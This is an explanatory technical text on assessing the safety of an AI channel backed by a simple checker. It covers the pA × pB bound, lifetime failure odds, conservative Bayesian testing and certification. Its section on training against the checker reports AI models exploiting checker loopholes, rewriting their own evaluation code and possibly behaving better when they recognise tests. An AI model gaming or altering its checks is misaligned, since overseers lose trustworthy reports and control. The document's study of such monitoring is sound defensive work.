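An upper bound on pB is a stronger claim than the same bound on a pfd. If a checker has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being imperfect, its chance of failing on a random demand is at most 10⁻⁴. The reverse does not hold, because a checker that fails on one demand in 10,000 is certainly imperfect.

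Littlewood and Rushby treat the checker as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same problem. pB is the fraction of those programs that are imperfect, weighted by how likely the process was to produce each one. This is why pB can be a probability even though the finished checker is already either perfect or imperfect.

Knight and Leveson came close to actually making such draws in their experiment. Of their 27 programs, 21 failed at least once, so a program from that process had roughly a 78% chance of being imperfect, or more if any of the other six had undetected faults. Nobody builds 27 versions of a real checker, so in practice people estimate pB by judgement, based on the problem, the developers and the analysis they did.

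### The proof

Suppose that pA and pB are known exactly. On a random demand, the AI channel either succeeds or fails, and the checker either is or isn't perfect:

| | Checker perfect | Checker imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| AI channel succeeds | No failure | No failure |
| AI channel fails | No failure, because the checker acts | The pair may fail |

Either channel can bring about the safe state alone, so three of the four combinations contribute nothing. This assumes that very little machinery connects the two channels, because a faulty connection could defeat both. What remains is

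P(pair fails) = P(pair fails | AI fails, checker imperfect) × P(AI fails, checker imperfect).

The first factor on the right is the chance that an imperfect checker also fails on a demand that has defeated the AI. Nobody knows it, but no probability exceeds 1, so

P(pair fails) ≤ P(AI fails, checker imperfect)

= P(AI fails | checker imperfect) × P(checker imperfect).

Knowing that the checker has a flaw somewhere says nothing about whether the AI will fail on this particular demand. P(AI fails | checker imperfect) is therefore just pA, and

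P(pair fails) ≤ pA × pB.

Replacing the unknown factor with 1 assumes that an imperfect checker fails every time the AI does, which Littlewood and Rushby call very conservative. With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. If an imperfect checker would still catch 99% of the AI's failures, the pair's true failure probability would be 10⁻⁷. The bound leaves out those catches because counting them would require knowing how often the checker's flaws coincide with the AI's failures, the quantity that makes two fallible channels so hard to assess.

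Littlewood and Rushby report that some audiences were sceptical of the independence step. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, explain it with two urns. One urn holds a ball for every possible demand, and a ball is black if the AI fails on that demand. The other holds a ball for every checker that the development process might have produced, and a ball is black if that checker falls short of perfection. (Zhao and colleagues use a slightly weaker standard than perfection, but the reasoning is the same.) If someone draws one ball from each urn, the colour of the demand ball carries no information about the colour of the checker ball.

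When both channels have ordinary failure rates, their failures depend on the same randomly drawn demand, which may be hard or easy. Whether the checker is perfect does not vary from demand to demand. A hard demand makes a flawed checker more likely to fail, but it can't make a perfect checker flawed. Hard demands may still cause the AI and an imperfect checker to fail together, but the bound already allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect checker fails whenever the AI does.

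The step holds only for given values of pA and pB. A real assessor does not know those values. Seeing the AI fail may suggest that the whole task is harder than expected, and so give the assessor reason to raise both estimates. Such links between an assessor's beliefs need separate treatment, as do causes that could make both channels fail at once.

### Why a valid proof of correctness does not qualify

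Littlewood and Rushby list three attributes that perfection needs for this argument to work. One is that it must guarantee that the checker does not fail on the demand in question. Otherwise, cases where the AI fails and the checker is perfect would add to the total probability of failure. Even quasi-perfection, meaning a pfd so small that no failure is expected in the system's lifetime, leaves a small remainder that the bound must include.

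Perfection must also be a global property, the same for every demand. "The checker handles this demand correctly" would guarantee success, but whether it is true varies with the demand, so a failure by the AI on a demand would be a reason to doubt that the checker handles that demand correctly.

Finally, the uncertainty must be aleatory, meaning it comes from chance in the world. The development process has some fixed chance of producing an imperfect checker, so the proof can treat pB as a number and leave doubts about its value for later.

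A valid proof of correctness is not a full substitute for perfection. It covers every demand, but it shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a checker for a hospital morphine pump provably enforces a maximum dose, but someone wrote the maximum in the wrong units. The proof is valid, and the checker lets through a lethal dose. Whether the checker fails therefore also depends on whether the specification is right. This adds an unknown to the calculation, and people can reduce their uncertainty about it by studying the specification.

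Hardware leaves another gap, because mathematical proofs concern abstract objects such as program code, not the physical computer that runs it (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998, *Assessing the risk due to software faults*). A proof of correctness is still among the best evidence for perfection, but an assessor has to turn it into a value for pB and cannot simply use the probability that the proof is valid.

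### Checkers that watch continuously

In a monitored architecture, the AI runs continuously, with no separate demands for the two channels to share, and it occasionally violates a safety property. Let fA be the rate of these violations, for example per hour.

Take a short interval of length δt. A hazard is missed if the AI violates a property in that interval and the checker does not detect it. Any checker that misses a violation is imperfect, so

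P(missed hazard in δt) ≤ P(AI violates a property in δt, checker imperfect)

= P(AI violates a property in δt) × pB.

The last line uses the same independence step as before. Dividing by δt and letting the interval shrink to zero gives

rate of missed hazards ≤ fA × pB.

If an AI agent violates a safety property once every 1,000 hours and its checker has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the expected rate of missed hazards is at most one per 100,000 hours. Littlewood and Rushby consider a 0.1% chance of imperfection (pB = 10⁻³) a relatively modest claim for a simple monitor, and it would cut the rate by a factor of a thousand. They offer the result as a formal basis for an existing rule in aircraft industry guidelines. The rule allows a main channel built to Level C to count as part of a system at Level A, the highest level, if its monitor is built to Level A.

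The formula covers violations that pass without an alarm. An alarm turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which may itself be dangerous, so some larger system has to take over. For the safety case, a checker has failed if it raises the alarm too late for the larger system to do so. By this standard, the braking monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulator was imperfect, even if its code had no bugs, because it could not prevent every crash.

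That experiment also showed that a checker's detection rate can drop when developers retrain the AI. Testers then have to measure pA or fA again, but an assessor can keep the same pB, because a perfect checker handles every kind of hazard. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) likewise argue in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a claim that software has no faults carries over to a new setting as long as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. A new version of an AI may not meet this condition. If it can send emails and the old one could not, the checker faces demands that nobody considered when assessing it.

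### What the product means for one checker

Suppose again that pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², and that the pair handles a million demands. The bound on the pair's pfd is 10⁻⁵, so the expected number of failures is at most 10. That figure averages two very different cases. There is a 99% chance that the checker is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 1% chance that the checker is imperfect, in which case the AI fails about 1,000 times and the checker might miss every failure.

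An ordinary system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ has the same average but behaves differently. Over a million independent demands, it almost always fails between 1 and 25 times, and its chance of having no failures is about 1 in 22,000.

Installing the same checker in 10,000 machines does not spread the risk, because either all the copies are perfect or all of them share the same flaw. With a hundred separately built checkers, each covering 10,000 of the million demands, the expected total would still be at most 10 failures. If their flaws were independent, the chance that at least one checker was imperfect would rise to 63%, but each imperfect one would let through at most about 10 failures. A regulator who most fears a disaster across the whole fleet might prefer the separate checkers, while one who wants the best chance of no failures at all would choose the single checker. Independence would need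 its own argument, because separate teams can misread a requirement in the same way.

The figure of 1,000 holds only if nobody reacts. The first missed hazard proves that the checker is imperfect, which raises pB to 1 and the bound to pA. If the million demands are spread over a year, an imperfect checker that misses every hazard will miss its first after about nine hours on average. An operator who notices and withdraws the checker within a day of that miss will see only a few failures. But a widely used AI service could receive a million demands a minute, and about 1,000 failures could then occur in the first minute. The harm from an imperfect checker therefore depends on how quickly someone notices, as well as on pA and pB.

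### The chance of any failure over a lifetime

The pair can fail only if the checker is imperfect, so the chance of any failure, over any number of demands, is at most the probability that the checker is imperfect, pB. This follows from the definition of perfection and doesn't require a value for pA or the independence step.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with single demands and leave lifetimes aside, but others had already worked out the lifetime arithmetic for a single program. In Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, the probability of surviving n independent demands is

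P(fault-free) + P(faulty) × (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the program's probability of failing on a demand if it is faulty. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays where it is. The same reasoning applies to the pair. In the worst case an imperfect checker fails whenever the AI does, so

P(no failure in n demands) ≥ (1 − pB) + pB × (1 − pA)ⁿ.

With pA = 10⁻³ and pB = 10⁻², the chance of at least one failure compares as follows with that of an ordinary system whose pfd is 10⁻⁵:

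| Demands | AI and checker, at most | Ordinary system with the same average pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 99.995% |

For a system that rarely has to act, the two kinds of claim come to much the same thing. They separate when there are many copies or frequent demands. Bertolino and Strigini show how quickly an ordinary failure rate runs out, using three hypothetical systems. These are the chances of getting through a whole lifetime without a failure:

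| System | Demands in its lifetime | pfd 10⁻³ | pfd 10⁻⁷ | pfd 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of one reactor, 30 years | 60 | 94% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Flight-critical system in 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | About 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Critical system in a million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | About 0 | About 0 | 5% |

In every row, a 99% probability of perfection would give at least a 99% chance of no failures. For the cars, even a pfd of 10⁻⁹, which is far beyond what testing can support, leaves a 95% chance of at least one failure. An AI product that takes billions of actions a year is in the same position as the cars.

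A probability of perfection alone, however, gives no information about how often the software would fail if it were imperfect. Strigini and Povyakalo consider aircraft software that is 90% likely to have no catastrophic faults. They argue that this alone would satisfy the aviation rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. But there would still be a 10% chance that the software has such a fault, and the fault could cause a failure on one flight in a hundred, which hardly anyone would accept.

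Bertolino and Strigini give two real examples of software that was built for very high reliability but had serious flaws. The Space Shuttle's first software had a bug with a more than 1% chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Even a short period of realistic testing can rule out faults as severe as Ariane's.

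pB limits the chance that failures happen at all, and pA, the AI channel's tested pfd, limits how often they happen if the checker turns out to be imperfect. Two pairs of values with the same product can therefore carry very different risks. With pA = 10⁻¹ and pB = 10⁻⁴, the bound is again 10⁻⁵. There is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of any failure, but if failures do occur, as many as a tenth of demands could end in harm.

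### When developers train the AI against the checker

Littlewood and Rushby had conventionally engineered software in mind and left adaptive systems for future work. AI developers often train a model with its checker in the loop, or try several models and keep the one that the checker stops least often. The AI then depends on the checker in a way that the two-urn model does not include. The argument below about the bound extends their reasoning and is not a result from their paper.

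Training with the checker can change pA, and the effect depends on how developers use the checker. For example, they can reward the AI whenever the checker approves its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language models and the automatic checkers that score them, mostly in training. Random errors by the checker mostly slowed learning, but mistaken approvals that the model could learn to trigger sometimes ruined it. The review describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly approved arithmetic answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. These studies measure accuracy, not critical failures, but a safety checker with a similar loophole could plausibly teach an AI to act unsafely.

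Another way is to let the checker override unsafe actions during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an AI trained this way can perform as well as the best safe policy, if the checker is perfect and intervenes only when necessary. The AI learns the task "free of the extra burden of handling safety". In this setup, an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so the AI has no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions, and its own pA may stay high.

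An experiment with a snake video game also suggests this. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each trained agent played 1,000 games without a safety shield. The agent that had trained without a shield did better than all those that had trained with one, including an agent that had lost 100 points for every blocked action.

Whatever the training did, the independence step still holds if pA is the true pfd of the finished AI, because that AI fails on a random demand with probability pA whether or not the checker is perfect. The bound also covers an AI that has learned to fail exactly where the checker misses failures, because the bound assumes that an imperfect checker misses every failure.

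The difficulty is with pB. If a flawed checker tends to produce a worse AI, the AI's failure rate is evidence about the checker, and pB has to take it into account. Suppose an assessor gives the checker a 1% chance of being imperfect. If it is perfect, training against it produces an AI with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. If it is imperfect, the AI exploits the flaw and has a pfd of 10⁻². The assessor's average for pA is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴, and multiplying by 1% gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶. But the pair can fail only if the checker is imperfect, and in that case pA is 10⁻². The correct bound is therefore 0.01 × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times higher.

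The link can also run the other way. If an imperfect filter lets some accidents happen during training and the AI is penalised for them, the AI may learn to avoid the hazards the filter misses. An assessor who knows only that developers used the checker in training can't tell which way the error goes.

Testing the finished AI helps, provided that something other than the checker judges the results. If testers let the checker decide what counts as a failure, they will record every hazard it misses as a success, and their estimate of pA will be too low when the checker is imperfect, which is the case that matters. They also need to record what the AI tried to do, since an effective checker blocks most of the AI's failures before they affect the outcome.

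In 2000, Littlewood suggested replacing pA, when independence is in doubt, with a cautious estimate of how often the main system would fail if the backup were imperfect. For an AI trained against its checker, this is an estimate of how often the AI could fail if the checker had misled it throughout training. An assessor with no basis for an estimate can use 1, which leaves pB as the bound for a single demand as well as for the whole lifetime.

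That last bound holds no matter how developers trained the AI, but only if the checker stays the same program throughout its use. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes experiments in which models could overwrite the code that evaluated them, and some learned to do so. If an AI can alter its checker, even one that started out perfect may not stay that way.

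## Estimating the AI's failure rate from tests and a partly stated prior

To use the product bound, an assessor needs a value for pA, the AI channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd). With testing alone, it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to support a pfd of 10⁻³ or lower at 99% confidence. An assessor who already has good reasons to trust the AI should need fewer. Bayesian inference includes those reasons through a prior, a probability distribution over the pfd's possible values.

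But nobody has such a distribution in their head. Bishop and colleagues point out that experts find it hard to give even one or two points on it and are very poor at judging its extreme tails. Analysts often pick a convenient curve that fits the little an expert has said, but this adds unjustified assumptions.

Suppose two assessors, Alice and Bob, each state that they are 90% confident that an AI's pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. If it is worse than that, Alice thinks it is about 10⁻³ and Bob thinks it is about 10⁻¹, but neither states this part of their prior. The AI then handles 50 demands without a failure. Bob is now 99.9% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, because a system as bad as he feared would almost certainly have failed by now. Alice is only 90.4% confident. The difference comes entirely from the unstated part of their priors.

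### The worst prior that fits

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, usually one or two. Many priors fit those beliefs, so the analyst finds the one that gives the least favourable result when updated on the test evidence, and reports that result. Anyone who shares the stated beliefs and accepts the tests as valid should be at least that confident.

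An assessor might be 90% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ and want to claim that it is at most 10⁻³. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior in this case has only two points. It puts the 90% at exactly 10⁻⁴, the highest pfd that the belief allows, and the other 10% just above 10⁻³, where the claim is barely false. The 10% is not placed at a much higher pfd because a few tests would expose a system that bad, whereas a system only slightly worse than the claim is the hardest to tell from a good one.

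After n clean demands, the assessor's confidence in 10⁻³ is then at least

0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ].

This starts at 90%, reaches 95% after 830 clean demands and 99% after 2,663. The same formula gives the cost of a weaker starting belief:

| Initial confidence in 10⁻⁴ | Clean demands to claim 10⁻³ at 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 2,663 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,103 |
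| 10% | 5,710 | 7,543 |
| Testing alone, no prior | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A sceptical assessor who uses a prior needs more tests than someone who uses none, and the two mean different things by "confidence". Without a prior, "99% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate above 10⁻³ would pass the tests at most 1% of the time. It doesn't account for how likely the system was to be that bad before testing.

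No number of failure-free demands can support a claim that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻⁴ here, because the assessor never said how far below 10⁻⁴ it might be.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to road testing of automated vehicles. For human drivers in the United States, the chance of a fatality was about 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile in 2013. In a widely cited study, RAND Corporation researchers calculated that a vehicle would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

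An assessor needs evidence for the 90%, and Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the record of similar systems, and verification of simple safety subsystems that back up the learned driving software. That is reasonable for a whole vehicle, but an assessor can't use such a prior for pA in the product bound. pA is the AI channel's failure rate without its checker, so the checker's simplicity would count twice, once in pA and again in pB. A neural network on its own has much less evidence to support a strong prior, so an assessor may have to use one of the lower rows of the table.

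### Turning confidence into a usable number

Safety calculations for a whole plant or vehicle are much easier with a single failure rate for each part than with a rate and a level of confidence in it. Some engineers reason that if they are 99% confident a part's failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵, they can treat 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified.

Let y be the claimed pfd and x the doubt about it. In the worst case, the pfd is exactly y if the claim is true, and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

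y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy.

With y = 10⁻⁵ and x = 1%, this comes to about 10⁻², ten times the 10⁻³ the engineers wanted to assume. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming 10⁻⁹ at the same confidence would hardly help. To justify 10⁻³ on belief alone, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴.

Even a little testing makes a big difference, since a single success rules out a pfd of 1. By the formula that Bishop and colleagues derive for this case, four clean demands are enough to bring the engineers' figure below 10⁻³. Their own examples start from a claimed pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁴:

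| Clean demands | Usable pfd if 90% confident at the start | If 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

These figures approach 5 × 10⁻⁴ but never go below it. An expert who thinks the system may have no faults can get a lower figure. If the 99% includes a 50% chance of no faults, 1,000 clean demands bring the usable figure down to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. That 50% would be hard to defend for a large neural network.

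The usable figure applies only to the next demand. Bishop and colleagues warn against raising it to a power to get the chance of surviving the next thousand demands, because the worst prior for one question is generally not the worst for another. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a prior in this way makes the results too optimistic.

### Predicting a run of successes

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solve the problem for a run of future demands. Their method accepts any number of stated beliefs and past failures.

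In their example, the assessor starts with almost no trust in the software. The assessor's prior divides the possible pfds into three ranges, split at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and gives each range the probability it would have if every pfd from 0 to 1 were equally likely. The assessor is therefore 99.99% sure that the pfd is above 10⁻⁴, but does not say how far above.

| Target | Clean demands needed with a full uniform prior | With only the three ranges |
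|---|---|---|
| 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 demands | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 90.2% chance of surviving the next 500 | 4,602 | 49,322 |
| 82.2% chance of surviving the next 1,000 | 4,602 | 51,882 |

These counts do not show that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, which is only a boundary between two of the ranges.

The tenfold increase comes from leaving the shape of the prior unspecified. A uniform prior spreads the doubt over pfds like 0.3 and 0.5, which the first few tests eliminate. The worst prior puts nearly all of the doubt just above 2 × 10⁻⁴, and a system with that pfd has about a one-in-ten chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row. An assessor with evidence that the pfd is unlikely to be near that value could add this belief to the prior and might then need far fewer tests.

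Failures increase the number of tests needed. For the 46-demand target, one failure raises the total from 46,861 to 52,320, and two raise it to 75,760. If the assessor has stated beliefs about only two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case chance of survival to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it again.

Developers who fix a fault often discard the earlier results and start counting again. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that keeping the failure on record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious. With the uniform prior and the 46-demand target, starting again takes 4,602 clean demands after the fix. Keeping the record takes 9,229 demands in total, so if the failure came on demand 100, about 9,100 more must pass.

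### When tests may be correlated

These calculations all assume that the tests are independent, which is often doubtful for AI agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step in an agent's run depends on what came before it, so a run of 200 steps may be closer to one test than to 200. Separate runs can also be related. The 328 cases in *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe behaviour by AI agents, come from 76 source tasks, so *AgentS4D* calculates uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

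Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor state how likely successive results are to be correlated. If the correlation is perfect, a system passes every test or fails every test, and a million passes give no more information than one. Real software rarely behaves like this, but a flawed testing process can produce the same results. If the tests are all easy, or the judge of the results misses failures, a bad system will keep passing however long the testing goes on. The same would happen with an AI that recognised tests and behaved better in them.

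In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to claim 10⁻⁴. Suppose the assessor also has a 1% suspicion that the results are positively correlated. Their result then gives these worst-case levels of confidence in 10⁻⁴. In the last column, the assessor is instead 75% confident that the system has no faults at all:

| Clean tests in a row | Tests certainly independent | 1% suspicion of correlation | 1% suspicion, system may be fault-free |
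|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

If assessors have a 1% suspicion that the tests are useless and no belief that the system may be fault-free, a million clean tests leave them with almost no confidence. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would almost certainly fail at least once in that many tests, while useless tests would almost certainly give a clean record. The longer the record stays clean, the more likely it is that the tests are faulty.

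This collapse depends on the worst prior, which assigns a "good" system a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵. After a million clean tests, most people would suspect the pfd is lower than that, but the assessor can use that suspicion only if they have a separate, defensible belief about lower failure rates.

A system with no faults would pass a million tests too. If the assessor thinks this is possible, confidence does not collapse, but it levels off at about

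0.75 / (0.75 + 0.01) = 98.7%.

More clean tests cannot push it higher, because a fault-free system and a useless test would both produce a clean record. To get past 99%, the assessor would need evidence about the testing process itself that reduces the suspicion below about 0.76%. This favours simple checkers, which might be fault-free. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect fault-free software in automated vehicles, which relies on imperfect machine learning.

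A few failures can help build confidence, because an isolated failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then eventually approach 100%, though only after much more testing. Testers could get part of this benefit by planting known failures to see whether the judge catches them. This would check the judge, but not whether the tests are as hard as real use.

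### Matching the tests to real use

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that a system can perform much worse in some conditions than it does on average. They tested a neural network that finds people in driving images. It found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the whole validation set (65%), but only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk (23%).

The 65% figure comes from a large sample, but it holds only for that mix of weather and light. If a fifth of real use took place in fog at dawn or dusk, and the network missed about three-quarters of people in those conditions, its overall miss rate would rise from about 35% to 43%. The estimate for fog is also very uncertain because it comes from only 22 people. Herd and colleagues therefore estimate the rate and its uncertainty separately for each situation, then weight the estimates by how often each situation occurs. The separate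 uncertainties also show testers where they need more data. The method relies on correct labels, since counting clear-day results as foggy ones makes the fog estimate too optimistic.

It is much harder to list the situations a general-purpose AI will face, and even harder to estimate how often each will occur. Attackers add to the difficulty because they choose the inputs most likely to cause a failure and change them when the defence changes. A random sample of last month's ordinary requests gives little information about how the AI will perform against attackers.

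Rare failures are hard to measure even when tests sample the right inputs. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures. That result puts an upper limit of about 1.5 × 10⁻³ on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, but it can't show whether fine-tuning has made failures rarer. The paper's method amplifies a failure so that its rate can be measured with few runs, but it only measures how often one specified failure occurs on a given prompt. To get a pfd, an assessor would also need to know how often such prompts occur in real use, and to count failures that nobody specified.

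### Judging what would have happened

Even a careful judge can struggle to tell whether a system failed, especially when a checker has stepped in. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned move. If the monitor allows the move, the outcome usually shows whether that was right. If it brakes, the danger may never appear, and a safe stop does not prove that the car needed to stop. Someone has to work out what would have happened if the car had not braked, often in simulation, and the answer then depends on how the simulation models other drivers.

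Estimating pA from an AI in service raises the same problem. Each action that the checker blocks may be an AI failure, but nobody saw its consequences. Counting every blocked action as a failure avoids having to reconstruct those consequences, but it would overstate pA if the checker raises many false alarms. It would also leave out the hazards that the checker missed.

The amount of detail in the records also affects worst-case confidence. Suppose the monitor fails once after a long clean run. An assessor who knows only that it failed can regain confidence after a finite number of further successes. But if the assessor knows that the failure was a missed hazard, and has stated beliefs only about the combined rate of missed hazards and false alarms, worst-case confidence drops to zero and stays there. This is because those beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor almost never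 misses a hazard, in which case even one miss is overwhelming evidence of a bad monitor.

The less detailed record therefore supports a stronger claim, although less detail should not increase confidence. Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse data can give dangerously optimistic results even when the assessor uses a conservative method. They propose recording the type of each failure and justifying a separate limit on how rare each type could be, after which confidence can recover.

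### What survives an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires testers to use the software version that the claim is about, and expects some road testing of every version.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an earlier version an assessor can keep. Suppose a vehicle has just completed the 69 million fatality-free miles in their example, and its developers then release a new version. The further miles needed depend on how sure the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe:

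| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the old one has an excellent record. The assessor started out 90% confident that the old version was a hundred times safer than human drivers, but has stated only how the new version compares with the old one. The same figures apply if the vehicle moves to a new city with the same software.

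Retraining a language model can change behaviour the developers were not trying to change, so it would be hard to defend 99% confidence that the retrained model is no worse on every critical property. AgentS4D tested 20 combinations of language models and harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and found that safety depended on the combination. A developer therefore also needs new evidence after replacing only the harness.

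*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives a similar warning about statistical certificates for agents with dangerous capabilities. These certificates put an upper bound on the chance that an agent completes a harmful task within a given number of attempts. They rely on assumptions, which audits do not test, about how the agent behaves and how far test results carry over to other settings. Changing those assumptions can substantially change the number of attempts a certificate allows.

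### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that regulators certify AI by statistical testing. A regulator would first publish an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the AI must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then test the AI on samples from that range and repeat the process after any material update or change of use. Their example is an automatic emergency braking system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation.

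They say that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. They do not give the number. To estimate a failure probability to within 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, it is

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The inequality gives such a large number because it doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. The standard calculation for a run without failures needs about 4.6 billion samples, or 77 minutes at the same speed.

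Even then, the result would not be the AI's failure rate in real use. The procedure measures how often disturbances make the network misclassify images it had classified correctly, so it leaves out every pedestrian the network misses without any disturbance. The target is also a rate per hour, while the procedure samples individual images. At ten images a second, and if one wrong image counts as a failure, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

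The procedure also relies on a normal curve fitted to the network's confidence scores, rather than a direct count of failures, to estimate how often a disturbance would cause an error. Levy and Perl report that, in a check on text with typing errors, the estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answers. That is accurate enough to distinguish 94% from 95%, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times the failure probability in their braking example. They acknowledge that language models' confidence scores often do not follow a normal curve when the text contains typing errors, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

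Their proposal to fix the acceptable failure rate publicly before testing begins doesn't depend on this procedure. A regulator could publish a target of 10⁻³ and then count failures directly on realistic demands. Many developers would have the resources to repeat that test after every update.

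## How likely it is that a simple checker is perfect

The product bound also requires a value for pB, the probability that the checker is imperfect. No number of tests can prove a checker perfect, so most of the support for a small pB has to come from the checker's design and analysis of it.

### What counts as evidence

Littlewood and Rushby argue that if a checker has few functions, its designers have a realistic chance of getting all of them right. The developers write a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the checker must do, and give reasons to believe that it captures the critical safety properties. They then prove that the program meets the specification, using software that checks every step of the proof. Some tools can save part of this work by generating the checker from its specification with a guarantee of correctness.

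Testing comes last, and the checker must pass every test. If this final round of proof and testing reveals a fault, Littlewood and Rushby would have the developers replace the whole checker, because a patched version would come from the same process that had just produced an imperfect one.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, ranks the ways a checker can be imperfect despite a proof. The biggest worry is a specification that is logically consistent but wrong. Researchers who ran automated analysis on specifications written without such tools, some of them for industrial use, found flaws in most. The second worry is gaps in what the proof covers, for example between a verified algorithm and the program that runs. Rushby puts errors in the proof software last, although non-specialists tend to worry about them most. Every major verification system had contained flaws,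 but Rushby knew of no false result that had reached wider use.

### Where 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ comes from

Littlewood and Rushby call values of pB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, citing Rushby's paper. In that paper, Rushby considers a main channel with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ and suggests that the checker's pB should be about the same. Rushby argues that careful work could reduce doubt about the specification to around 10⁻⁴, doubt about gaps to a similar figure, and doubt about the proof software to 10⁻⁵ or less. These add up to about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

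None of these figures is a measurement. The target came from what the whole system needed, and the ranking of the hazards came from Rushby's personal experience. Littlewood and Rushby say that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities and that they have "little idea what values might be assessed in practice". They therefore used the weakest value in the range, 10⁻², in their own example.

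Littlewood and Rushby's best empirical argument comes from aviation. The guidelines for aircraft software list 57 assurance objectives at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. Rushby matches these levels to failure rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. It is hard to see how Level A's one extra objective, a stricter rule about test coverage, could make software fail a hundred times less often. Rushby explains this by treating the objectives as evidence that the software has no faults at all, which each higher level makes more likely. He and Littlewood add that the safety record of such software supports the approach.

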